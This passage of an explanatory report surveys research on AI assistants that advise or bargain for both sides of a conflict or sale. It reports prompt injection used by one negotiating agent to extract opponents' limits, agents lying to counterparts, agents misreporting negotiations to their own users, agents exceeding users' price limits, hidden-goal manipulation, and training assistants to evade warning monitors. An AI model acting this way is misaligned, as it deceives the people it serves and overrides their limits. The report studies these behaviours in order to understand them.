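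Many of the people whom Wan and Hwang interviewed used AI to calm down and to look at a situation from several angles, and some said that it had kept conflicts from escalating or made them more empathetic. The friends a person would otherwise ask may be flattering too. One woman explained that her female friends almost always took her side and blamed the man, whereas she wanted a third party's analysis.

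The interviewees' belief that AI is neutral is weak evidence that it is, because people who received flattering answers from AI in Cheng and colleagues' study also found it objective. The interviewees' reports of feeling calmer are more credible, since people can usually tell whether they are still angry. But the sample was small and young, and everyone in it had chosen to use AI this way. People whose relationships had suffered may have been less likely to volunteer.

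### What couples report

Few researchers have asked whether both partners in a couple seek such advice. *ASIDE* (2026), a study of a tool that helps couples look back on an argument, reports that 13 of its 20 participants had used AI tools after conflicts. The participants were 10 couples, so both partners had used AI this way in at least three couples, though not necessarily after the same conflict. People who join a study of an AI tool are also more likely than most people to use AI.

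Mashable's *Can ChatGPT really help you win an argument with your partner?* (2025) describes how Samantha, 24, and her partner of five years each asked ChatGPT about their arguments and got very different feedback. They saw this as a problem and switched to using it together, passing the phone back and forth. She says this made their arguments "constructive rather than explosive". The conflicting advice didn't lead to lasting escalation because they compared the feedback they got.

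Another woman in the article, Jaya, keeps her use of ChatGPT secret from the man she is dating. She has learned to tell it to argue against her, but she worries that if he started using it, he wouldn't do this and it would agree with everything he said. She is in effect trying to keep the assistance one-sided. If he is also using it secretly, neither of them will discover the conflicting advice the way Samantha and her partner did.

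For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, Harrison Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who blame chatbots for the end of a long relationship. Most described a spouse who used ChatGPT against them. One woman said her husband answered her with pages of AI-generated text defending his point of view, until she asked him to stop. Several people felt "ganged up on" when a partner quoted the AI's verdict in an argument. Another woman's husband cited ChatGPT against a marriage counsellor who had challenged him, and refused to go back.

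These accounts describe tactics that the experiments did not capture. Participants in the experiments wrote one short message, but a spouse with an assistant can send 30 pages in an evening and cite a seemingly independent authority. If both partners did this, each could spend the evening using an AI to rebut text that the other had sent without properly reading it.

The accounts don't show how often this happens or whether the AI caused the break-ups. Harrison Dupré looked for relationships that had failed, and mostly heard from the partner who hadn't used the chatbot, often during a divorce or custody battle. She acknowledges that some of these marriages may have been bad and that the AI may have been right to suggest leaving. Someone who has already decided to leave may also talk to ChatGPT more, in which case the failing marriage caused the heavy use. Samantha's happier story doesn't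 show that ChatGPT helped, either, because she and her partner might have learned to argue better without it.

### From one advised person to two

In the experiments, an AI assistant advised one person at a time, and the other person in the conflict never replied. Escalation between two advised people is therefore a prediction from these studies, not a finding. The prediction rests on good evidence about how often assistants agree with their users, weaker evidence about whether this makes people less willing to apologise than they would be without advice, and almost entirely anecdotal evidence about what they then send to the other person.

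The prediction could fail even if every step holds for each person separately. Half the people who received sycophantic advice still apologised or admitted fault, and one apology may be enough to end a quarrel. Sam's assistant might also explain Leila's cold message charitably. In the experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, negative suggestions did not make people's own typing harsher.

In Richardson's equations, hostility grows without limit only if people react strongly enough to each other's messages. An experiment can't measure those reactions unless the other person writes back.

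## Trials in which AI agents bargain for both people

When two AI agents bargain, each always answers the other. Researchers can run the same sale thousands of times and change only one agent's model, instructions or information, which isolates how the assistants affect each other. But no person edits the messages, refuses to approve a bad offer or stays angry about one, so the results apply better to delegates than to advisers whose users read every draft.

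### Stronger and weaker models

In Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025, AI agents traded real belongings for 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to come across. Each interview became the instructions for a personal agent with $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a workplace chat channel without consulting anyone.

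Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of using Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees later exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000. Many items sold in more than one market, so the researchers could compare the same item's price when Opus or Haiku represented the buyer or the seller.

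For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference is 12 or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The agents chose whom to deal with, so Opus may have got better prices partly by finding keener buyers.

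The two price effects almost cancel out. By these estimates, if a buyer and a seller both switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only 23 cents. As in the adoption game, each person gains by upgrading, but if both do it, neither gains much on price. However, Anthropic's estimate assumes that the two effects simply add up, so it can't show whether a strong agent behaves differently against another strong one.

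The employees hardly noticed the difference. They saw the results of all four markets, without knowing which models had produced them, and rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. In ordinary life, people would probably notice even less, because they wouldn't see what another model could have got them.

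Still, this is weak evidence that people can't tell. With only 28 people, a result of 17 to 11 is compatible with the true share who prefer Opus being anywhere from about 42% to 76%. A couple of dollars may also matter little to someone spending a $100 gift. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, so they may have been unusually trusting of the agents and relaxed about prices.

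Simulations have produced much larger gaps. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five models over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon. Each model bargained as both buyer and seller with every model, including itself, over the same 600 items. Each agent had a secret price limit and up to ten rounds to reach a deal, and the seller always named the first price. The table shows how some pairs of models divided the joint gain when they reached a deal, and what the bicycle from the earlier examples would cost if its buyer and seller divided their 40 dollars the same way.

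| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Buyer's share of the gain | Bicycle price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 48.5% | $60.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | o3 | 61.8% | $55.28 |
| o3 | o3 | 32.3% | $67.08 |
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | $75.36 |

When the seller uses o3, a buyer who switches from Gemini 2.5 Flash to o3 nearly triples his share of the gain but still gets less than a third of it. Giving both people the same model therefore doesn't guarantee an even split. The seller has an advantage because she names the first price, and o3 exploits this more than the other models do. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times the lowest price it could accept, while the others opened at about twice theirs.

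All five models date from 2025, although Yale still described them as leading models in December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The size of the gap also depends on the models and the goods. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more in simulated retail sales.

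### Tough and friendly instructions

Telling an agent to bargain hard, as someone with a weaker model might do to compensate, made no detectable difference in Project Deal. Items from sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because these sellers had set higher asking prices. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its user had asked. Still, people chose their own instructions, and a trial with 69 participants could easily have missed a modest effect.

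Instructions mattered in the competition behind *Advancing AI Negotiations*, which was large enough to detect modest effects. All 253 entrants used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so their agents differed only in their instructions. The agents bargained over a chair, a lease and a job in about 120,000 negotiations. The version later published in a scientific journal covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan, MIT's business school. Another model scored each entrant's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and self-interest).

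Agents with warm instructions reached deals more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue for another, they also earned more points for themselves and created more joint gain. But warm agents earned less than cold ones from the deals they made. For example, a warm agent that closes 8 in 10 negotiations and earns 18 points per deal would average 14.4 points per negotiation, while a cold agent that closes 6 in 10 and earns 21 per deal would average 12.6. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they made but created less joint gain.

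Warm agents may bargain harder than their earnings per deal suggest. The additional deals they close are probably difficult ones with little to gain, which would lower their average even if they bargained as well as other agents in easy cases. The entrants also wrote their agents' instructions themselves, so warm agents may have done well partly because people who valued warmth wrote better instructions in general.

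Every agent in the competition faced every other, so dominant agents met each other, but the analysis relates each agent's results only to its own instructions. It therefore doesn't show what happens when two dominant agents meet, which is what we would most like to know about two-sided assistance. Dominance had no significant effect on the chance of a deal when averaged over all opponents, but pairs of dominant agents could still have failed often.

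An agent can do well for its user and still be liked by the other side. The most successful entry overall had its agent write private notes before each negotiation on its goals, its limit and what the other side probably wanted. The agent reached a deal 81% of the time. It scored above 93% of entries for the value it claimed, 99% for the joint gain it created and 97% for the impression it left on counterparts. An executive might prepare in the same way with an assistant before a meeting, as in Rana's experiment.

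### How much joint gain two agents find

Two agents can match or beat two trained people at finding joint gains. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used cases from a negotiation course at an American business school. In one case, about a job offer with several terms, it compared 23 pairs of students with pairs of agents that used the same model on both sides. The students averaged 0.87 on a normalised measure of joint gain. GPT-5 scored 0.96, GPT-5.2 0.92, Claude Opus 4.5 0.80 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.75.

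The researchers then added a routine that made each agent track what the other side wanted and plan its next move. With this routine, no model did significantly worse than the students. This result supports the more hopeful version of the adoption game, in which the total increases when both sides have assistants. The models tested are all at least a year old, and newer ones have probably improved.

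PieArena also had GPT-5 bargain against students, which resembles one-sided assistance. When they bargained only over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the joint gain, similar to the 60–40 split that Rana's figures imply when only one executive has an assistant. In a job negotiation with seven terms, the students got 53.8%, a lead that could be due to chance. An AI's advantage over an unassisted person may therefore be greatest when price is the only issue. But the students had just been coached for cases like the job negotiation, which could also explain the difference.

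In simulations by Bergemann and colleagues, agents bargaining over price rarely deadlocked. They completed about 94% of the sales in which some price suited both sides, while perfect bargainers in the sealed-offer model complete only 56%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the agents could make repeated offers and look up past prices, and their price limits followed a different pattern. Still, these agents seem more inclined to give way than to hold out until a sale fails.

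Giving way can also be a problem if an agent gets nothing in return. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, interior and warranty. They gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to one agent, both or neither. The table shows how well each side did, where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is that side's ideal deal.

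| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When sellers' agents knew that the buyer badly wanted a luxury interior, they should have charged more for it, but they mostly just provided it. Their written reasoning shows that informed agents understood what the other side wanted, often before the negotiation was half over. But when they made concessions, they usually gained little or nothing on their own priorities. When sellers gave up the car model or interior they preferred, the final price was within $1,000 of what it was when buyers gave way. The price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

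The improvement for buyers facing an informed seller is too large to be due to chance, but the seller's loss may be due to chance. These results appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, the seller's average drops from 0.39 to 0.31 when only the seller is informed, while the buyer's stays at about 0.56. By this measure, the information hurt the seller and didn't help the buyer, although the increase in failed negotiations, from 13 to 22 in 100, could also be due to chance.

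When both agents knew each other's priorities, the two sides' combined result in completed deals rose by about 5%, mostly to the buyer's benefit. A well-informed assistant, like the delegates in the chip game, may therefore be better at helping the pair than at helping the person it represents.

Cosentino and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by making agents state, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. The proposals looked more sensible, but the deals were no more efficient, and slightly more negotiations failed. Two reasonable offers don't necessarily fit together. If the seller offers a better warranty for a higher price while the buyer offers to pay more for quicker delivery, the agents still have to work out how to combine the two.

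### Leaked and broken limits

An agent can reveal its user's limit in the first message. In Project Deal, an agent looking for a bike said it had up to $100 to spend, which was its whole budget. The seller's agent asked for $75 and they settled on $65, so it isn't clear that revealing the budget cost the buyer anything. A seller's agent set on getting the highest possible price could have used that information to hold out for more.

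An agent can also reveal its limit without stating it. In the Yale simulations, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer conceded faster than any other model, giving up about two thirds of its remaining gain in each round, so an opponent that waited could see how much it was willing to pay. Averaged over all opponents, it got only 24% of the joint gain. It also completed the fewest purchases, 86% of the possible ones, so conceding quickly didn't bring it more deals.

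Some agents try to find out the other side's limit. The entry that claimed the most value in the MIT competition used prompt injection, which means putting text in a message that the other AI treats as an instruction, to get opposing agents to reveal their positions and strategies. Whenever they later proposed worse terms than they had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept them. Opposing agents rated it among the worst 4% of entries to deal with. The technique worked against GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may resist it better.

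Agents can also agree to deals that leave their users worse off than no deal. For a third of the items in the Yale simulations, no price suited both sides, so both agents should have walked away. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. When o3 faced itself, neither side accepted a price beyond its limit. Stanford HAI describes an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone when its user wanted to spend $500. In the bargaining theory above, the worst that can happen is that a worthwhile sale fails, because people always refuse a price beyond their limit, but an agent may not.

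False statements were common too. In PieArena, the lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Many models had higher rates when they bargained over price alone, where most of the arguments are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in those over price alone.

Lying brought little reward. Zhu and colleagues report that each unit by which an agent lied more than its opponent was associated with a 3.2 percentage point larger share of the joint gain. If a unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, as seems likely, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro's lie rate and Grok 4's lower one corresponds to less than one percentage point. That is a weak incentive for an arms race, but it also means that agents may deceive people for almost no benefit to anyone.

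### Losing track of what the user wants

An agent that bargains well can still pursue the wrong goal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a five-minute chat what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. The employees also ranked ten books, and the agents put 61% of the pairs in the same order as their users did, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

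The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because the agents knew too little about their users. When Anthropic reran the trades with other models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. Missing information had also caused a mistake in Project Deal, where an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one they already owned. Laboratory trials don't reveal this problem because they give agents the user's preferences as exact numbers, which few people could provide for a real purchase.

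Pan and colleagues tested whether agents bargain better when the user stays involved, in 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games with eight models. In some runs, an AI played a user who answered the agent's questions and had to approve the final deal. The other side's agent always worked from written instructions. Agents with a simulated user earned 13.7% more on average.

Most of this gain probably came from the other side's share. The gains were largest in the sale of a single item (36%) and the division of $100 (26%), where the two sides mostly compete over a fixed amount. There was no significant gain in two games where players could trade things they valued differently. User involvement apparently helped agents claim a larger share of the total but did not help them increase it. If both users were involved, much of the advantage might disappear.

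Involving users also led their agents to make more offers and concede less with each one. The agents presented a flexible wish as a fixed condition in 17% of runs, compared with 3% without a user. One user called a figure a target, not a minimum, but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. If both agents did this, they could lead their users to reject a good deal. For example, the bicycle seller might hope for 65 dollars but accept 40, while the buyer hopes to pay 55 but would go up to 80. If each agent presents its user's hope as a limit and believes the other, a sale that would leave the two people a combined 40 dollars better off looks impossible.

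Some agents misled their own users. In 14% of the runs with a user, the agent misreported the negotiation, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. One pressed its user to accept a price by falsely saying that the seller had refused to go lower. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misleading either the user or the other side had almost no relation to earnings.

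When the simulated user paid no attention and answered every question with a phrase like "I'll leave it to you", the gain in earnings disappeared, but the agent still misled the user in 8.6% of runs. With a proper briefing at the start, followed by the same kind of answers, about half the gain returned. Real users may behave differently. For example, they may become suspicious or ask to see the conversation, which the simulated users couldn't do.

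### What a person reading each draft could catch

Someone who reads every draft could prevent some of these problems but not others.

| Problem | Could the user catch it in a draft? |
|---|---|
| Buying something the user doesn't want | Yes, if the draft names the item |
| Stating the user's budget or limit | Yes |
| Accepting a price beyond the limit | Yes, by comparing two numbers |
| Calling a flexible wish non-negotiable, or inventing facts | Usually, but the user may not object |
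| Giving something up for nothing | Sometimes, by comparing the draft with the last offer |
| Conceding so quickly that the limit shows | Rarely, because it takes several offers to see the pattern |
| Misreporting what the other side said | Only by reading the other side's messages too |
| Bargaining less well than the other side's model | No |

Human review protects people from their own assistant's mistakes better than from those of the other person's assistant, because users are more likely to correct mistakes that hurt them. A seller will delete a sentence that reveals the lowest price she would accept, even if she never noticed the prompt injection that caused it. She has less reason to delete a mention of an invented rival bidder, which might get her a better price.

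Like the human filter in the chip game, review can also remove good ideas along with bad ones. Someone who checks a car contract for needless concessions might delete one that was about to be traded for something more valuable.

The other person's reaction is harder to predict. If the bicycle seller's agent opened at three times its limit, as o3 tended to, it would ask for about 120 dollars. Another agent would make a counteroffer, but a human buyer might leave or write something rude. In PieArena, students reached a deal with GPT-5 in about 92% of sessions, though they were completing a course exercise and had little reason to walk away. The MIT researchers also had people negotiate with the competition's agents, and people's impressions correlated moderately with those of AI counterparts (r = 0.54). Ratings by AI counterparts may therefore roughly indicate which agents would annoy people,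 but not what an annoyed person would do next.

A weaker model is the hardest of these problems to notice because its drafts can look fine. An offer to sell a broken bike for $38 is polite, clear and within the seller's limit. To discover that the price is too low, the seller would have to compare it with something outside the conversation, such as the price of similar bikes or a second assistant's opinion.

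## Simulations of persuasion and pressure between AI agents

AI agents often make false claims when they bargain, although in PieArena the agents that lied more gained very little from it. Lying could still spread if companies train assistants on their negotiation results, because training reinforces whatever works. Rival companies would then have a reason to train their own assistants to detect the new tactics or copy them. Researchers can use simulations to test whether tactics and defences develop this way, by training either side or both and then replaying the same negotiation.

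### Training on bargaining results

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had pairs of agents bargain over everyday goods such as rice and soap. The agents played the sealed-offer game, but with up to six rounds and a message with each price. There was always a price that suited both agents. GPT-5.2 read the transcripts and scored how honest each agent had been about its price limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. It also scored credulity, meaning how readily an agent accepted claims it couldn't check.

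Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, took part without special training. When one side knew both limits, its honesty score averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. One seller that could have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a "fair price". But the side that knew less still got 58 to 70% of the joint gain. It often opened with a price beyond the other side's limit, and the informed side, which knew that a deal was possible, gave way. Not knowing the other side's limit helped it somewhat as being unable to concede helps the representative in Schelling's example.

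The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The reward was the agent's share of the joint gain, regardless of honesty. The clearest results come from negotiations in which the trained side knew both limits. Training only the buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the joint gain, which would be 18 dollars in the bicycle sale, and lowered the buyer's honesty score by 0.35. Training only the seller raised prices by 35% or 47% of the joint gain, depending on the method, and lowered the seller's honesty score by up to 0.72. With one method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on its deals.

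When the agents could exchange only prices and not messages, the trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared. The trained seller still demanded high prices, but in one condition it closed 2.5% of sales, down from 63% with messages.

After both sides were trained together, the agents closed fewer deals than before, at prices that favoured the seller, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of what was possible. In one condition, the seller's average gain rose by 15% of the possible total while the buyer's fell by 22%. In the bicycle sale, the seller would gain 6 dollars more and the buyer 8.80 dollars less.

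This is the closest thing to an observed arms race between assistants, because each side faced an opponent that was also being trained, whereas in most other studies at least one side stays the same. Only the attack improved, however. When neither side knew the other's limit, the jointly trained sellers became less honest, by 0.24 to 0.43 points, but the buyers became slightly more credulous, by about 0.15 points. Some of the aggression was in the prices rather than the words. In an example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the trained and untrained agents wrote nearly the same pleasantries, but the trained agent's offers went past the other side's limit.

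The experiment used one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, in one kind of game. The agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so a reputation for lying couldn't hurt them. The AI judges that scored honesty agreed closely on which agents were more honest but less on the exact scores. A person checked only 20 negotiations. In the joint training, a single model played both roles, whereas two people's assistants may come from rival companies. *IB-RL (2026)* is more realistic in this respect because it trains two separate models with opposed goals against each other in open conversation.

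### When one side can simply refuse

Persuasion may matter less than the habits of the agent being persuaded. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, ran 1,049 games among 15 agents. In each game, a requester tried to raise money for a cause from a holder, which had $100 and instructions to keep as much as it could. Every agent played both roles against every other agent, so the researchers could work out how much of the variation in the amounts given was due to each side.

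The holder's identity explained 47% of the variation and the requester's identity 2%. Part of this gap comes from a few extreme agents, including three holders that gave away almost nothing and two models that the researchers had trained. Without these agents, the holder's share was 22% and the requester's was 4%. The pairing of requester and holder explained only about 3%, so few requesters were especially good at persuading particular holders. For this game at least, testing agents one at a time would have predicted most of what happened when two of them met, apart from the large share of variation due to chance.

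Sadab and colleagues also tested whether a different appeal would help. They told requesters to speak either for one identifiable person in need or for a group in a crisis. About 80% of messages named a person in the first version, compared with 44% in the second. But requesters raised 19.8% of the money with the first appeal and 22.0% with the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

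The holder's first answer was more revealing. Holders that more often refused the opening request tended to lose less overall, and small first gifts rarely led to large losses. Holders gave away everything in 4% of games when the first gift was $5 or less, and in 95% when it was over $50.

Training could create or destroy this resistance. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant always played the persuader. After training, the share it gave away as a holder rose from 12% to 84%, probably because the conversations contained almost no refusals. The buyers that became more credulous as they learned to bargain had a milder version of this problem. A company that trains an assistant only to win may weaken its user's defences without noticing.

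In another test, Sadab and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate either successful requesters or holders that never gave anything. The table shows how much of the money the requester got.

| | Untrained holder | Trained holder |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained requester** | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| **Trained requester** | 99.0% | 2.1% |

Better persuasion added 8 points against a weak holder and 2 points against a strong one. In this game, better defence easily offset better persuasion. However, the untrained requester was already taking nearly everything, so better persuasion could add little.

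The game was also unusually easy for defenders, because its rules forbade requesters to deceive and a holder lost nothing by refusing. The trained holder kept all its money in 98% of games by turning down every request. In the bicycle sale, an assistant that refused every offer would protect its user from a bad price, but the user would never get a bicycle.

### Lies and threats over a meeting

Refusing is a problem when both sides need an agreement, as they do when arranging a meeting. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues had two agents schedule a meeting for their users. One agent tried to get the time its user preferred, and succeeded in 2.7% of runs when told to negotiate fairly. The researchers then told it to use persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, it had tools for making threats and imposing penalties, such as filing a negative report on the collaboration.

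| Instruction | Got the preferred time | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

On a scale where the preferred time is worth 1, an acceptable time 0.5, and a costly time or no meeting 0, the persuading agent gained almost nothing on average because its failures cancelled out its successes. The failures usually occurred when Claude Sonnet 4.6 represented the other user. Claude would offer a compromise, and the persuading agent would reject it and hold out for its preferred time. Coercion followed a similar pattern, but those runs were limited to 8 messages instead of 12, so some of the 44.7% that ended without agreement might have reached one with more time.

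Deception, by contrast, raised the average score by 0.29, so a user who cared only about the calendar would want an assistant that lies. Lying helped much more here than in PieArena, perhaps because an agent can't check whether the other user really has a flight to catch. This is worrying when both people have assistants, because it gives each side an incentive to use one that lies, which could start an arms race. But only one agent tried to influence the other in these runs. If both had invented flights, they might have failed to agree on a meeting more often, as happens in theory when both sides commit to a position.

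Instructions to stay honest gave limited protection. In other scenarios from the same study, one agent was told to persuade another to approve a proposal without making anything up. It made false claims in 57% of these conversations, compared with 3.5% when it had no instruction to persuade. The target agents handled threats better than lies. When they rejected a proposal after a threat, they usually pointed out the threat and said that it made no difference. Developers can also train agents not to threaten, and the two Claude models that played the influencing agent almost never did.

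### Anger and rival persuaders

An assistant that writes in an angry user's voice might put pressure on the other side, or it might end the conversation. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) gave each buyer's and seller's agent one of six emotional states, including neutral, and had them bargain over 350 products. They tested every combination of buyer and seller emotion, so this is one of the few studies with all four cells of the ideal test. The table shows how often the agents reached a deal.

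| | Neutral seller | Angry seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral buyer** | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| **Angry buyer** | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The rates are low partly because in half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was too small for any acceptable deal. Even so, anger made deals much less likely. If an angry seller reduced the chance of a deal by the same proportion whatever the buyer's mood, two angry agents would reach a deal in 0.2% of negotiations. The actual figure is lower, but it represents only about 3 deals, so it is weak evidence that two angry agents make each other worse.

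Angry buyers got sellers to cut prices about twice as fast as neutral buyers did, but nearly always walked away before they could benefit. Happy buyers reached deals in 28.9% of negotiations, compared with 15.3% for neutral buyers, without paying more. Fearful buyers got the largest discounts, 17.4% on average, but reached deals in only 3.5% of negotiations.

The models are old. The prompts also told angry agents to be firm as well as angry, though a shorter prompt that named only the emotion gave similar results. A more serious limitation is that an angry agent never calms down, whereas a person might send a rude draft, regret it and return the next day.

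Persuasion can also change an agent's recommendation without causing an open dispute. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks (2026)* describes simulated social networks in which one agent argued for a policy or two agents argued opposite sides. With two persuaders, the outcome depended more on the topic and the model being persuaded than on the persuaders' identities. This fits the finding that holders mattered more than requesters. In a Salesforce article about the work, *When Agents Meet* (2026), Venkit, Wu and colleagues report that adding an opposing persuader destabilized the debate instead of balancing it. With two persuaders, 57.8% of the agents based on GPT-4o, an older model, swung back and forth, about three times as many as with one.

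The agents acknowledged changing their minds in fewer than 0.2% of their messages, although the researchers' separate tests showed that their positions had moved. A user who reads the conversation between two delegates may therefore see no sign of when their own delegate gave in. To notice the change, they would have to compare its final recommendation with their original request.

### How easily AI persuades people

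When assistants only advise, people make the decisions, so it also matters how well AI persuades them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations, most of them about British policy. Champion debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses, moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

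In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21 pence, compared with a chat about something else.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent another eight hours practising with it and studying its replies. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

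These results suggest that an assistant's effect on persuasion depends on its role. Practice with the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results, so a coach may add little persuasive power. An adviser that drafts long replies could add much more if its user sends them unchanged. If both people do this, each receives more claims than they can check, like the spouses who got pages of ChatGPT's arguments in an evening. They may then have to rely on their own assistant to judge the other person's arguments, and nobody in these experiments had an assistant for that.

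AI's influence on opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters more in a relationship than in a sale, which takes only a moment of agreement.

An assistant could also try to persuade its own user. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a monthly payment had moved by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, though a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

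The chatbot had few opportunities for hidden persuasion. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic discussions, 40% of people never had a conversation in which it mentioned a basic income. This is reassuring about an assistant with a hidden political agenda, but less so about one with a stake in the user's negotiation. A seller who asks for help with a sale has already raised price and payment, so an assistant that favours its maker's escrow service would have a chance to promote it every time. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes moved about five times as much as in the eight-week trial, and some of the effect remained three weeks later.

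### The assistant as a defence

A person's own assistant might spot false claims that the person misses. The most direct test of this is *LLM Wardens* (2026), in which Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues had 120 people discuss decisions with an AI before making them, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. In some conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person to a fund with a high fee. For half the participants, a second AI, called a warden, read the conversation and sent them private warnings. The warnings reduced the first AI's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%.

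The warden was a weaker model than the manipulator. In simulations with AI in place of the human participants, manipulators succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. Someone with a weaker assistant may therefore still have a decent defence against manipulation, even though weaker models tend to get worse prices, because a warden only has to notice that something is wrong and doesn't have to bargain better than its opponent.

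The warden also raised false alarms. When the first AI was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated honest advice to maximise expected returns as manipulation. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warden's 35-point benefit in manipulative conversations outweighs its 8.6-point loss in honest ones only when at least about one conversation in five is manipulative. The rate may be that high in some online marketplaces, but is hopefully lower in most conversations between spouses.

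*AI Watchdog* (2026), a study by Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, found a smaller benefit. The 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an AI that used manipulative tactics, such as favouring a brand. Without warnings, they followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. Simple warnings at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7%. Three other designs, which briefed people in advance, asked them to write a response, or did both, had no significant effect.

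The warnings didn't teach people to recognise manipulation. In every group, most participants never flagged a manipulative message. They resisted more while they saw the warnings, so they might be just as vulnerable in a conversation without them. This could give people a reason to keep using an assistant even if they would prefer that nobody had one.

Both experiments tested the defence against an AI that participants had turned to for help, not against another person's assistant. That AI never saw the warnings and wasn't trained to evade them, but a company could train an assistant against popular wardens until its messages no longer triggered a warning. The warden also had only one task, whereas a personal assistant would have to bargain and protect its user at the same time. Training for persuasion and profit has weakened agents' resistance, so it may be safer to have a separate model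 give the warnings.

False alarms could do particular damage in a personal quarrel. If Sam sends Leila a sincere apology and her assistant warns her that he is trying to manipulate her, she has a new reason to be angry, and so does he if she accuses him of it.

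## Evidence on collusion from markets and repeated games

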